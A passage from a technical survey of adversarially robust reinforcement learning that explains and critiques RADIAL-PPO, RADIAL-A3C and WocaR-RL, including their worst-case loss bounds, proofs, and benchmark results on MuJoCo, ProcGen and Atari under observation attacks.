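With the chosen $\psi=0.005$, a limit 100 above the centre ends up about 61 above it.

With perfect measurements, the robust agent transmitted 2.38% less data than an ordinary one. It made the same decisions as the ordinary agent would with perfect measurements about 83.3% of the time, and this share stayed steady for measurement errors up to the 10 watts assumed in training. As the errors grew, the ordinary agent matched those decisions less often, falling to 42.2% of the time at 20 watts.

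These tests drew the errors at random, 200 times for each error size, so they show robustness to noisy sensors but give little evidence of robustness to an adversary. The proof also has a problem, because the published rule for passing an interval through a linear layer multiplies lower limits by the weights to get new lower limits, which is correct only if no weight is negative. For the unit $1.05-x$ in the example network, with $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the rule gives a lower limit of 0.15 and an upper limit of −0.05. If the software follows the printed rule, its Q-value ranges are not guaranteed to contain the true values, and the steady decisions were observed in simulation but not certified.

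## RADIAL-PPO and RADIAL-A3C: bounding the policy's loss

A DQN agent chooses from a short list of Q-values, so training can push their ranges apart. A policy network that controls a robot's motor has no separate output for each possible action, because the motor can apply any torque between two limits. The network outputs a mean torque, and during training the agent samples its action from a Gaussian around that mean. For such tasks, Oikarinen and colleagues bound the policy's loss directly, in a method they call RADIAL-PPO. They also adapted the idea to A3C, an older algorithm that trains a policy network.

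The overlap loss from RADIAL-DQN does not work for continuous actions. Its sum over the other actions would become an integral over every action except the one taken, $a$. Excluding a single point does not change the value of an integral, so the loss would penalise $a$ for overlapping with itself. Neighbouring actions cause the same problem, because a Gaussian policy cannot separate a torque of 0.5 from one of 0.501, which is almost exactly as likely. In practice, training could only estimate the integral from randomly sampled actions, and the network would still not provide bounds on individual actions to compare.

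### The worst-case policy

PPO's loss for an action depends on its advantage $A$ and on the ratio $\rho$ of its new probability to its old one. (For continuous actions, "probability" here means probability density.) If the policy sees $\hat s$ instead of $s$, the ratio becomes

$$\rho(\hat s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid\hat s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

The agent recorded the denominator when it collected the data, and the advantage is also a fixed number during the update. A perturbation can therefore raise the loss only by changing $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$. Let $\underline\pi$ and $\overline\pi$ be guaranteed limits on this probability within the radius, computed with IBP. RADIAL-PPO replaces the policy's probability with

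$$\pi^{\text{wc}}(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\underline\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } A\ge 0\\ \overline\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

An action that turned out better than average gets the lowest probability a perturbation could give it, and one that turned out worse gets the highest. The result is called the worst-case policy, although a single perturbation might not be able to produce it. Its probabilities may not add up to 1, and two actions in the same state may need different perturbations to reach their worst values.

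The adversarial loss is the ordinary PPO loss with $\rho^{\text{wc}}=\pi^{\text{wc}}(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ in place of $\rho$:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\min\left(\rho^{\text{wc}}A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho^{\text{wc}},1-\eta,1+\eta)A\right)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is PPO's clipping width, not the margin of the overlap loss. Setting $\eta=0.2$ gave the best results on seven simulated robotics tasks in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017).

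### Why this is an upper bound

The bound still holds with clipping, even though clipping cuts off large changes in the ratio. We can show this by simplifying the loss separately for each sign of the advantage.

- If $A>0$, the loss equals $-A\min(\rho,1+\eta)$. It falls as $\rho$ rises to $1+\eta$ and is flat from there on. The largest loss therefore occurs at the smallest possible ratio, which $\underline\pi$ provides.
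- If $A<0$, the loss equals $|A|\max(\rho,1-\eta)$. It is flat up to $1-\eta$ and rises from there on, so the largest loss occurs at the largest possible ratio, which $\overline\pi$ provides.
- If $A=0$, the loss is zero for every ratio.

In each case, no perturbation within the radius can produce a loss above the one computed from $\pi^{\text{wc}}$. This holds for every recorded action, so it also holds for the batch average. The true worst loss may be lower, because IBP limits can be too wide and the bound allows each action its own worst perturbation.

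The proof works because, as Schulman and colleagues explain, PPO's clipping removes the effect of a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. A perturbation that makes a good action much less likely therefore always increases the loss. Clipping also means that once even the lowest probability of a good action gives a ratio above $1+\eta$, the adversarial loss has no gradient for that action until the agent collects new data.

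The released RADIAL code computes the loss differently from the published formula, as the minimum of six terms: the clipped and unclipped products for the lowest, highest and clean ratios. The case analysis above shows that both always give the same number, although Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) describe the code's version as a different loss in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. The smallest of the six terms comes from the lowest ratio when the advantage is positive and from the highest when it is negative. As in RADIAL-DQN, a weight $\kappa$ balances the adversarial loss against the nominal one.

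### The Gaussian case

For a motor-control policy, the probability density of an action depends on the action's distance from the mean. IBP gives lower and upper bounds, $\underline\mu$ and $\overline\mu$, for each coordinate of the mean. In the version that Andam and colleagues write out, the spread does not depend on the observation, so perturbing the observation can change only the mean.

For each coordinate, the lowest density results from the end of the interval that is further from the action. The highest results from the point of the interval closest to the action, which is the action itself if it lies inside the interval. If the old policy is the same as the current clean one, the ratio in one dimension is

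$$\rho^{\text{wc}}=\exp\left(\frac{(a-\mu)^2-(a-\mu^{\text{wc}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the clean mean, $\mu^{\text{wc}}$ the chosen point of the interval and $\sigma$ the standard deviation.

Suppose the agent applied a torque of 0.5, the clean mean is 0.3 with limits $[0.1,0.6]$, and $\sigma=0.5$. The action lies 0.2 from the clean mean.

| | A = 1 | A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case mean | 0.1 | 0.5 |
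| Distance from the action | 0.4 | 0 |
| Probability ratio | exp(−0.24) ≈ 0.79 | exp(0.08) ≈ 1.08 |
| Clean loss | −1 | 1 |
| Upper bound on the loss | −0.79 | 1.08 |

With $\eta=0.2$, the first ratio lies just below the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping would raise it to 0.8, but the minimum in the PPO loss selects the unclipped value, so the bound stays at −0.79.

The two cases also train the network differently. When the advantage is positive, the network can lower the bound by moving the far limit, 0.1, closer to the action. This narrows the range of means or shifts all of it towards the action. When the advantage is negative and the action lies inside the interval, the worst-case mean is the action itself, so small changes to the limits make no difference. The adversarial loss can then fall only if $\sigma$ grows, and only the nominal loss can move the mean away from the bad action.

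With several motors, the formula multiplies the ratios of all coordinates, as if one perturbation could push every mean to its worst point at once. If a robot had six motors, each with the numbers above, the ratio for a positive advantage would be $\exp(-1.44)\approx0.24$. A real perturbation might lower the ratio much less, because all six means come from the same observation.

### RADIAL-A3C

A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs several copies of the agent in parallel. Its loss has a policy term $-A\log\pi(a\mid s)$, a squared error $A^2$ for the value estimate and a bonus for varied actions. RADIAL-A3C again uses the lowest probability in the policy term when the advantage $A$ is positive and the highest when it is negative. This bounds the policy term from above because the logarithm rises with the probability. The other two terms keep their clean values.

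The Atari agents have discrete actions, and a softmax function turns one score per action into probabilities. An action's probability is lowest when its own score is at its lower limit and all the other scores are at their upper limits. If two actions have scores in $[1,2]$ and $[0,0.5]$, the first action's probability lies between $1/(1+e^{-0.5})\approx0.62$ and $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx0.88$.

Because the actions are discrete, Oikarinen and colleagues could also train A3C with an overlap loss. They trained each agent normally for 20 million steps, then with RADIAL for another 10 million while increasing the radius to 1/255. The table gives mean rewards over 20 games, first without an attack and then under PGD at 5/255.

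| Game | Plain A3C | RADIAL-A3C, strict bound | RADIAL-A3C, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −17.85 | 20.8 / 20.8 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,109 / 115 | 760 / 313.5 | 1,036.5 / 712 |
| RoadRunner | 34,420 / 350 | 32,545 / 29,485 | 34,825 / 31,545 |

The overlap loss again did better, but the strict bound did not fail on RoadRunner as it had with DQN. At 5/255, both versions outscored RADIAL-DQN's 23,820 on that game, though they scored lower than RADIAL-DQN without an attack. Part of the robustness at small radii came from A3C itself. At 1/255, plain A3C won every game of Pong by 21 points and scored 31,040 on RoadRunner, while standard DQN scored −21 on Pong and 0 on RoadRunner.

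### Later steps remain unbounded

RADIAL-PPO calculates advantages from rewards and value estimates gathered on clean observations. The bound covers changes in the probability of the recorded action, but not changes in that action's value if the attack continues. The method also doesn't bound the value network's outputs, but this does no direct harm when the agent is deployed because only the policy network chooses actions.

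In the ledge example, suppose the robot could instead stay where it is and collect a safe 0.5. On clean data, stepping onto the ledge still has a positive advantage, so RADIAL-PPO raises the lowest probability of that step. The robot learns to walk onto the ledge reliably even when its observations are wrong. As with RADIAL-DQN, the loss does not discourage the step if the next move remains vulnerable.

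In *A Unified and Constrained View*, Andam and colleagues worked out what is missing for a bound on the return. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of the clean policy and $\tilde\pi$ the same policy as it acts under an optimal attack. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\tilde\pi}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[D_{TV}(\pi,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

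where $s\sim\pi$ means that the states are those the clean agent visits, with later ones discounted. The first term corresponds to RADIAL's loss without clipping. It measures how bad the attacked agent's actions would be in those states if the attack stopped after one step. The second term allows for the attacked agent ending up in other states. It grows with the total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between the clean and attacked action probabilities, which is the quantity that SA-PPO tries to keep small.

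RADIAL leaves this second term out, so its loss alone cannot certify the return. The omitted term can be large. For $\gamma=0.99$ its coefficient is 19,800 times the largest advantage, so an average distance of 0.01 adds 198 times the largest advantage to the possible loss. Reducing the first term often reduces the second too, because a policy whose probabilities barely change under perturbation does well on both.

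### Simulated robots under the MAD attack

Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-PPO on the MuJoCo robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Each agent trained for about 4.1 million steps, with robust training starting after the first quarter and $\kappa$ set to 0.5. Their main attack was MAD. They also tried a "compounding" attack, which uses a learned model of the robot to simulate three steps ahead and looks for the perturbation that moves the simulated path furthest from its normal course. Both attacks had a radius of 0.075.

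| Robot | No attack | MAD | Compounding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 5,252 | 4,475 | 4,350 |
| Hopper | 3,738 | 3,252 | 3,439 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,724 | 4,480 | 4,383 |

The agents kept between 85% and 95% of their reward under MAD. Overall, Oikarinen and colleagues reported better results under attack than earlier methods had achieved. On HalfCheetah, however, plain PPO did better at small attack radii, because the robust training reduced reward by more than such weak attacks could.

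MAD is a lenient test for RADIAL-PPO. It maximises the difference between the clean and perturbed action distributions, which *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) measures by the KL divergence. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, this means moving the mean by as many standard deviations as possible. RADIAL-PPO trains on bounds for this same movement, and MAD does not select for harmful actions.

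In 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a plain PPO agent on Walker2D, with no robust training, kept 4,469 of its 4,620 points under MAD at a radius of 0.05, but scored only 914 under Robust Sarsa, which looks for actions of low value. On Hopper at 0.075, one version of SA-PPO scored 3,443 under MAD and 1,236 under Robust Sarsa. The compounding attack does not replace Robust Sarsa as a test, because it is designed to change the robot's path rather than reduce its reward, and it did about as much damage as MAD. RADIAL-PPO's high scores in 2021 are therefore weak evidence of how it performs in the worst case. When Andam and colleagues tested a RADIAL-PPO agent on Hopper with stronger attackers in 2026, its score fell from 3,487 to 859.

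### ProcGen and unfamiliar levels

ProcGen is a set of video games that generate new levels automatically, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels each of FruitBot, CoinRun and Jumper and evaluated them on the full distribution of levels. They trained RADIAL-PPO for 25 million steps and used the adversarial loss after the first 2.5 million, at radii rising to 1/255. They set $\kappa$ to 0.5 without tuning it.

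The table gives mean rewards over 1,000 episodes in which the agents sampled their actions from the policy, first without an attack and then under PGD at 5/255.

| Game and levels | PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| FruitBot, training | 28.11 / 8.58 | 24.59 / 24.19 |
| FruitBot, full distribution | 24.63 / 7.37 | 22.18 / 21.82 |
| CoinRun, training | 9.27 / 6.40 | 7.98 / 7.94 |
| CoinRun, full distribution | 7.99 / 5.64 | 7.14 / 6.89 |
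| Jumper, training | 8.90 / 5.43 | 8.09 / 8.21 |
| Jumper, full distribution | 5.84 / 4.55 | 5.52 / 5.53 |

The attack took away almost none of RADIAL-PPO's reward, even at five times the radius used in training, and this was also true on new levels. However, its natural reward on the training levels was 9% to 14% lower than plain PPO's. On Jumper and on CoinRun's training levels, natural reward was also lower when the agents always took their most likely action. In those same settings, plain PPO still scored slightly higher under attack at the training radius of 1/255 (for example, 8.18 against 7.90 on CoinRun's training levels), and RADIAL-PPO did better only against larger perturbations.

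On Jumper, new levels reduced reward more than the attack did. Plain PPO's reward fell by about 3.1 points from the training levels to the full distribution, and PGD at 5/255 on the full distribution lowered it by another 1.3. RADIAL-PPO eliminated the loss from the attack, but its reward still dropped by about 2.6 points on the full distribution. On FruitBot, RADIAL-PPO's natural reward on the full distribution was competitive with plain PPO's except when the agents trained on only 10 levels.

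PGD is again an attack that chooses each perturbation without considering later steps. The ranking on Jumper also changed when Wu and Vorobeychik tested agents at radii of 10/255 and above in 2022. They found that plain PPO was the most robust of the earlier agents on that game.

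## WocaR-RL: learning the value of a policy under the worst attack

Liang and colleagues describe an agent that has to walk home past rocks and a bomb. Two policies get it home when its observations are correct, so they earn similar natural rewards. One route stays well away from the bomb, while the other passes so close that a slight change of action can lead the agent into it. SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO could make the agent's actions more stable on either route, but they give it little incentive to choose the safer one.

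WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) trains an extra network, the worst-attack critic, to estimate how much reward would follow each action if an optimal attacker perturbed every later observation. The policy learns to choose actions that do well on both this estimate and the ordinary reward estimate. An earlier workshop paper, *Efficiently Improving the Robustness of RL Agents against Strongest Adversaries*, proposed an operator for estimating a lower bound on a policy's value under attack.

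### Which actions an attacker can cause

Liang and colleagues write the reachable action set of a policy $\pi$ in a state $s$ as

$$\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi)=\{a:\ \pi(\hat s)=a\ \text{ for some }\ \hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the deterministic policy that the agent follows after training. In games it picks the highest-scoring action, and in motor control it uses the mean of its Gaussian as the action.

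In practice, WocaR-RL uses bounds on the network's outputs to find a larger set $\hat{\mathcal A}_{\text{adv}}$ that contains this one. For discrete actions, this larger set is almost exactly the set $\Gamma$ that Oikarinen and colleagues used for greedy worst-case reward. For continuous actions, it is the box between the bounds on the mean action, which may include combinations of torques that no single observation could produce.

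The reachable action set depends on the policy, so the agent can shrink it by learning to act more consistently. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also plans for bad outcomes, but those outcomes come from randomness in the environment, which the agent can't reduce in this way.

### The worst-attack operator

Zhang and colleagues' equation for the worst-attack value takes a minimum over perturbed observations. Liang and colleagues write a version for individual actions, with a minimum over the reachable action set:

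$$(\underline{\mathcal T}^{\pi}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\right]$$

This worst-attack Bellman operator turns one set of action values into another. It assumes that the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and that the attack begins at the next state $s'$. DQN's target has the same form, but with a maximum over all actions instead of a minimum over reachable ones.

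For stepping onto the ledge in the earlier example, the operator gives $0+0.9\times(-1)=-0.9$, while DQN's target is 0.9.

Applying the operator again and again leads to a single answer, whatever the starting values. Suppose two sets of values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, differ by at most $d$ for any state and action. Let $a^*$ be the reachable action with the lowest value under $Q_2$. Then

$$\min_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\le Q_1(s',a^*)\le Q_2(s',a^*)+d=\min_{a'}Q_2(s',a')+d.$$

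The same holds with $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ swapped, so the two minima also differ by at most $d$. The rewards cancel, averaging over next states can't increase the difference, and the discount factor multiplies it by $\gamma$, so after one application the values differ by at most $\gamma d$. With $\gamma=0.9$, 50 applications reduce any initial difference to about 0.5% of its size.

An operator with this property is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, a set of values that it leaves unchanged. An optimal attacker always makes the agent take the reachable action with the lowest worst-attack value. The worst-attack values therefore satisfy the equation and are the fixed point.

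Using the larger set $\hat{\mathcal A}_{\text{adv}}$ turns this exact answer into a lower bound. A minimum over more actions can't be higher, so applying the new operator to the true worst-attack values lowers them or leaves them unchanged. The operator also preserves order, which means that lower inputs never give higher outputs. Further applications therefore never raise the values, and they converge to a fixed point at or below the true one. If a method instead overlooks some reachable actions, its fixed point may be too high.

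### How loose bounds become pessimism

The small network from the first section illustrates a possible drawback of the larger set. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with clean observation $x=1$. The network chooses the next action, and a separate worst-attack critic assigns values of 1.0 to left and −3 to right.

At $\epsilon=0.1$, the IBP intervals for the two actions overlap, so the larger set contains both. With $\gamma=0.9$, the critic's target is

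$$1+0.9\times(-3)=-1.7.$$

But the true set contains only left, so the correct target is $1+0.9\times1.0=1.9$. Applying the sloping-line bounds from the first section to the difference between the two Q-values would also exclude right and give 1.9.

The intervals overlap by only 0.1, yet the target falls by 3.6. The size of this error depends on how bad the wrongly included action is. If the critic gave the action "right" a value of 0.9 instead of −3, the target would be 1.81, almost the same as the correct one. Loose bounds therefore do the most harm near hazards, where one wrong action would be disastrous. The agent may learn to avoid these places even if its policy already handles every allowed perturbation there.

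The errors can also add up over an episode. If the larger set lowers a single backup of the true worst-attack values by at most $\delta$, the fixed point can be too low by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\delta$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

Training can reduce the pessimism by making the policy more stable and its bounds tighter. Liang and colleagues start with a small radius and raise it gradually. In WocaR-DQN, they intend the weight on the worst-attack values to rise more slowly than the radius, which gives the network time to tighten its bounds before the pessimistic values have much influence.

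### The three losses

The first loss trains the worst-attack critic $\underline Q$ on recorded transitions:

$$L_{\text{est}}=\frac1N\sum_t\left(\underline y_t-\underline Q(s_t,a_t)\right)^2,\qquad \underline y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in\hat{\mathcal A}_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1},\pi)}\underline Q(s_{t+1},\hat a)$$

For discrete actions, finding the minimum only requires comparing a few numbers. For continuous actions, WocaR-RL uses 50 steps of gradient descent to search the box for the action with the lowest value.

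Training with this loss doesn't require episodes collected under attack, because a transition recorded when the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ would have been the same if an attacker had caused that action. Only the reachable action set depends on the current policy, and training recomputes it at every update.

Two rival methods, ATLA and PA-ATLA, alternate between training the agent and training an attacker by reinforcement learning. PA-ATLA uses the PA-AD attacker. Both need extra episodes to train the attacker. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* that old episodes are of little use because the best attacker depends on the current policy, which changes throughout training.

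The second loss teaches the policy to prefer actions with high worst-attack values:

$$L_{\text{wst}}=-\frac1N\sum_t\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,\underline Q(s_t,a)$$

The third loss is a regulariser. Like SA-PPO's penalty, it discourages changes in the policy's output under perturbation, but it gives each state a weight:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac1N\sum_t w(s_t)\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s_t)}\mathrm{Dist}\left(\pi(s_t),\pi(\hat s)\right),\qquad w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

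Here Dist measures the difference between two action distributions. The state importance weight $w(s)$ is large when the best and worst actions have very different ordinary Q-values. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found a high weight when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and a low weight in a state where the choice of action made little difference.

In the version of the ledge example where the robot can end the episode at A with a safe 0.5, the weight is $0.9-0.5=0.4$ at A and $1-(-1)=2$ at B. The regulariser therefore weights the stability of actions five times as heavily on the ledge as in front of it.

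The policy trains on the sum

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\kappa_{\text{wst}}L_{\text{wst}}+\kappa_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the nominal loss of the base algorithm. The two added terms support each other. A more stable policy has fewer reachable actions, which brings its worst-attack value closer to its ordinary value. Where the policy can't become stable, the second loss steers the agent elsewhere.

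### WocaR-PPO

In PPO, the policy learns from an estimated advantage $\hat A$ for each recorded action. WocaR-PPO replaces this number with

$$\hat A(s_t,a_t)+\kappa_{\text{wst}}\,\underline Q(s_t,a_t)$$

and keeps PPO's clipping. In the Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah experiments, $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ rose linearly from 0 to 0.8.

For the robot at A, suppose the current policy steps onto the ledge half of the time. Its average value is 0.7, so stepping has an advantage of 0.2 and staying has an advantage of −0.2. Plain PPO would learn to step. If a perturbation can still make the robot move right at B, the worst-attack values are −0.9 for stepping and 0.5 for staying. With $\kappa_{\text{wst}}=0.8$, the combined numbers are

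$$0.2+0.8\times(-0.9)=-0.52\quad\text{and}\quad-0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.2,$$

so the robot learns to stay. If the regulariser later makes it move left at B under every allowed perturbation, the worst-attack value of stepping rises to 0.9. The combined number for stepping is then 0.92, and the robot learns to use the ledge again.

PPO has no network for ordinary Q-values, so WocaR-PPO can't compute $w(s)$ from its definition. It uses $V(s)-\min_a\underline Q(s,a)$ instead, the gap between the ordinary value of the state and the lowest worst-attack value of any action.

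### WocaR-DQN

DQN has no separate policy network, so WocaR-DQN trains three Q-networks. The first, $Q_v$, learns ordinary Q-values and has the usual slowly changing copy $Q_{v'}$. The worst-attack critic $\underline Q$ is the second. The third is a "robust" network $Q_r$, which chooses the actions. Its bounds determine the reachable action set, and it also receives the regulariser. Liang and colleagues print its target as

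$$y^r=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\left[\kappa_{\text{wst}}(t)\,Q_{v'}(s',a')+\left(1-\kappa_{\text{wst}}(t)\right)\underline Q(s',a')\right].$$

The weights in this formula appear to be the wrong way round. Liang and colleagues describe $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ as the weight of the worst-attack value. They keep it at 0 for the first 2 million steps and then raise it to 0.5 over the next 4 million, so training should start out ordinary and gradually become more cautious. Under the printed formula, however, $Q_r$ would start with worst-attack values alone and gradually add ordinary ones. Both versions end with equal weights, so only the course of training differs. Sun, one of the method's inventors, repeats the formula unchanged in the dissertation *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

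The maximum causes a second problem, which exchanging the weights would not fix. It assumes that the agent can choose its next action freely, although an attacker may be able to change that action. When the robot steps from A to B, the best next action is left, which earns 1 and ends the episode. Its ordinary value and its worst-attack value are both 1, because the worst-attack value of an action assumes that the agent takes it. With any weights, the target for stepping onto the ledge is therefore $0.9\times1=0.9$, and the robot prefers stepping onto the ledge to staying.

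The worst-attack critic gives this step a value of −0.9, but the target for the same step doesn't use it. That value would affect $Q_r$ only one step earlier, when the robot decides whether to go to A. If the software follows the printed formula, WocaR-DQN depends on the regulariser to protect the agent from an attack at the next state. Mixing $Q_v(s,a)$ with $\underline Q(s,a)$ for the current action, as WocaR-PPO does with the advantage, would avoid the problem.

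### The certificate does not extend to the trained critic

The lower-bound proof applies to the operator's fixed point, which a trained critic only approximates. The critic's squared loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so its estimates can exceed the true worst-attack value.

The critic also has to estimate the value of actions that the agent rarely takes. If the robot has learned to move left at B, its recent experience contains few moves to the right, yet the minimum depends on how bad moving right would be. Overestimating that value leaves the agent exposed to a danger, while underestimating it makes the agent avoid a harmless state. The policy also changes during training, so the critic is always learning the values of a policy that the agent is about to replace.

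For continuous actions, gradient descent adds another source of error, because it may miss the lowest value inside the box and make the target too high. Liang and colleagues found that 50 steps were enough to converge to a good solution in MuJoCo, but that solution may not be the minimum.

Their paper also gives conflicting accounts of the box. In the algorithm description, WocaR-PPO bounds the policy with IBP, or with IBP plus a tighter backward pass, and uses a gradient-based search for the regulariser. In the experiment notes, PGD, which is a gradient-based search, computes the bounds, and the regulariser uses a convex relaxation, the family of methods that includes IBP. PGD finds only some of the actions that an attacker can cause, so a box built from them may leave out worse ones. Even the exact fixed point might then not be a lower bound.

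The experiment notes may have swapped the two methods. Nakanishi and colleagues describe WocaR-RL as combining convex relaxation with "heuristic gradient iterations", which would fit a version in which a relaxation computes the box and gradient steps search for the worst action inside it. Sun repeats both conflicting statements, so only the code behind the experiments could show which version produced the results. The policy objective for WocaR-PPO also lacks a minus sign and, as printed, would make good actions less likely. This is almost certainly a misprint, because an agent trained that way could not have earned the reported rewards.

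The reachable action set also assumes that an action depends only on the current observation, but WocaR-PPO's policy is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. An attacker can influence this information over many steps and cause actions that no perturbation of the current observation alone would cause. Bounds that vary only the current observation do not cover these actions.

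Liang and colleagues tested the critic by comparing its estimates with rewards under attack while training agents on Walker2d and Ant. The two curves followed a similar trend, which suggests that the critic's estimates reflect whether an agent is becoming more or less robust. But the comparison doesn't test the lower bound, because reward normalisation puts the critic's values on a different scale, from about −4 to 2 on Walker2d, where rewards run into the thousands. Rewards under known attacks also give only upper limits on the worst-case reward.

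### Results on simulated robots

Liang and colleagues tested each agent on four MuJoCo robots under five attacks (random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD). They trained 100 attackers of each learned type and reported the agent's lowest reward against any of them. This is a much harder test than the MAD attack in RADIAL-PPO's original experiments. The table gives the mean natural reward over 50 episodes, then the lowest mean reward under the five attacks.

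| Robot and radius | Plain PPO | RADIAL-PPO | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 / −660 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 / 160 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 / −2,580 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

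WocaR-PPO had the highest worst reward on all four robots. Its large lead over RADIAL-PPO came from attacks designed to minimize long-term reward. On Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO scored higher under MAD (4,494 against 4,177), but under PA-AD it scored 1,395, 27% of its natural reward, while WocaR-PPO scored 2,722, or 65%. The WocaR-PPO agent had learned to walk with its body lowered.

SA-PPO's results on Ant resemble the route past the bomb. The agent earned a reward of 4,662 under the MAD attack but −1,296 under PA-AD, which plans ahead. Its actions changed little under perturbation, but that was not enough to protect it from PA-AD.

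Training against one attacker may not protect an agent from another. On Hopper, PA-ATLA-PPO, which was trained with PA-AD attackers, scored 2,521 under PA-AD, close to WocaR-PPO's 2,579. Under SA-RL, which it had not trained against, it scored only 1,529, while WocaR-PPO scored 2,390. WocaR-PPO does not train against a particular attacker, so it cannot adapt to a single attack.

The extra robustness sometimes reduced natural reward. WocaR-PPO's natural reward was 15% lower than plain PPO's on HalfCheetah and about 1,100 points lower than RADIAL-PPO's on Walker2d. On Hopper and Ant, it was similar to or higher than plain PPO's.

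Liang and colleagues trained 30 agents and reported one of "medium performance" for each method, because results differed so much between training runs. This is fairer than reporting the best agent, but they don't say which score they used to rank the agents, and the table doesn't show how much the 30 agents' scores varied. A small lead, such as the 178 points over PA-ATLA-PPO on Ant, could therefore be due to chance.

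The network's memory may also explain some of WocaR-PPO's gains. WocaR-PPO and the ATLA methods used LSTMs, while the plain PPO agents used fully connected networks, which have no memory. A policy that remembers earlier observations might be harder to mislead by altering the current one. WocaR-PPO's lead over plain PPO therefore doesn't show how much the worst-attack critic contributes.

### Results on Atari games

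On Atari, Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-DQN with SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN under 10-step PGD, PA-AD and MinBest, an attack that takes one gradient step to make the preferred action less likely. The table gives natural reward and reward under PA-AD at a radius of 3/255.

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 18.7 | 21.0 / 13.2 | 21.0 / 19.7 |
| Freeway | 30.0 / 9.5 | 33.1 / 10.8 | 31.2 / 12.3 |
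| BankHeist | 1,245 / 489 | 1,178 / 508 | 1,220 / 754 |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 / 5,516 | 44,675 / 1,290 | 44,156 / 8,239 |

The differences between agents again depended on the attack. On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN scored almost the same under PGD, at 38,576 and 38,720, but under PA-AD WocaR-DQN earned more than six times as much reward as RADIAL-DQN. WocaR-DQN was the most robust of the three agents on these games, but PA-AD's planning attacker still reduced its natural reward by more than four fifths on RoadRunner and about three fifths on Freeway.

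The reward also varied widely from episode to episode. On RoadRunner, the standard deviation under PA-AD was 2,766 for WocaR-DQN and 4,684 for SA-DQN, while their means differed by 2,723. One caption in the paper lists 50 test episodes for these scores and another lists 1,000, so it is unclear how precise the means are.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) reports that WocaR-DQN lost every game of Pong by 21 points at a larger perturbation radius.

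The worst-attack critic also works with A2C, a simpler relative of A3C. Liang and colleagues tested this combination on BankHeist, where they could compare it with PA-ATLA. Under the PA-AD attack at 3/255, WocaR-A2C scored 879, PA-ATLA-A2C 757 and plain A2C 314. Without an attack, WocaR-A2C scored 1,089 and plain A2C 1,228.

### Which parts of the method matter

Liang and colleagues removed parts of WocaR-PPO to see what each one contributed. Without the state importance weights, the agents were less robust on all four MuJoCo robots. Adding the weights to SA-PPO made that method more robust, so the weights are useful even without a worst-attack critic.

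Removing the whole regulariser also reduced robustness. But on Hopper, WocaR-PPO without its regulariser still did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA without theirs. Liang and colleagues conclude that the worst-attack values make the decisive contribution. This comparison supports their conclusion better than the one with plain PPO, because the ATLA agents also had LSTMs.

They also trained WocaR-PPO agents with 40 different values of $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ between 0 and 1 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Higher values gave more reward under attack and less natural reward. With values close to 0, the agents behaved much like ordinary PPO agents and did very badly under attack. A user can therefore choose how much natural reward to give up, but $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ does not correspond to any guaranteed level of reward.

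Liang and colleagues suggest that a tighter relaxation could improve the method, but their ablations do not vary the tightness of the bounds. So it is hard to know how much reward the agents lost by avoiding states that looked dangerous only because the bounds were loose.

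## CAROL: bounding the return of simulated rollouts

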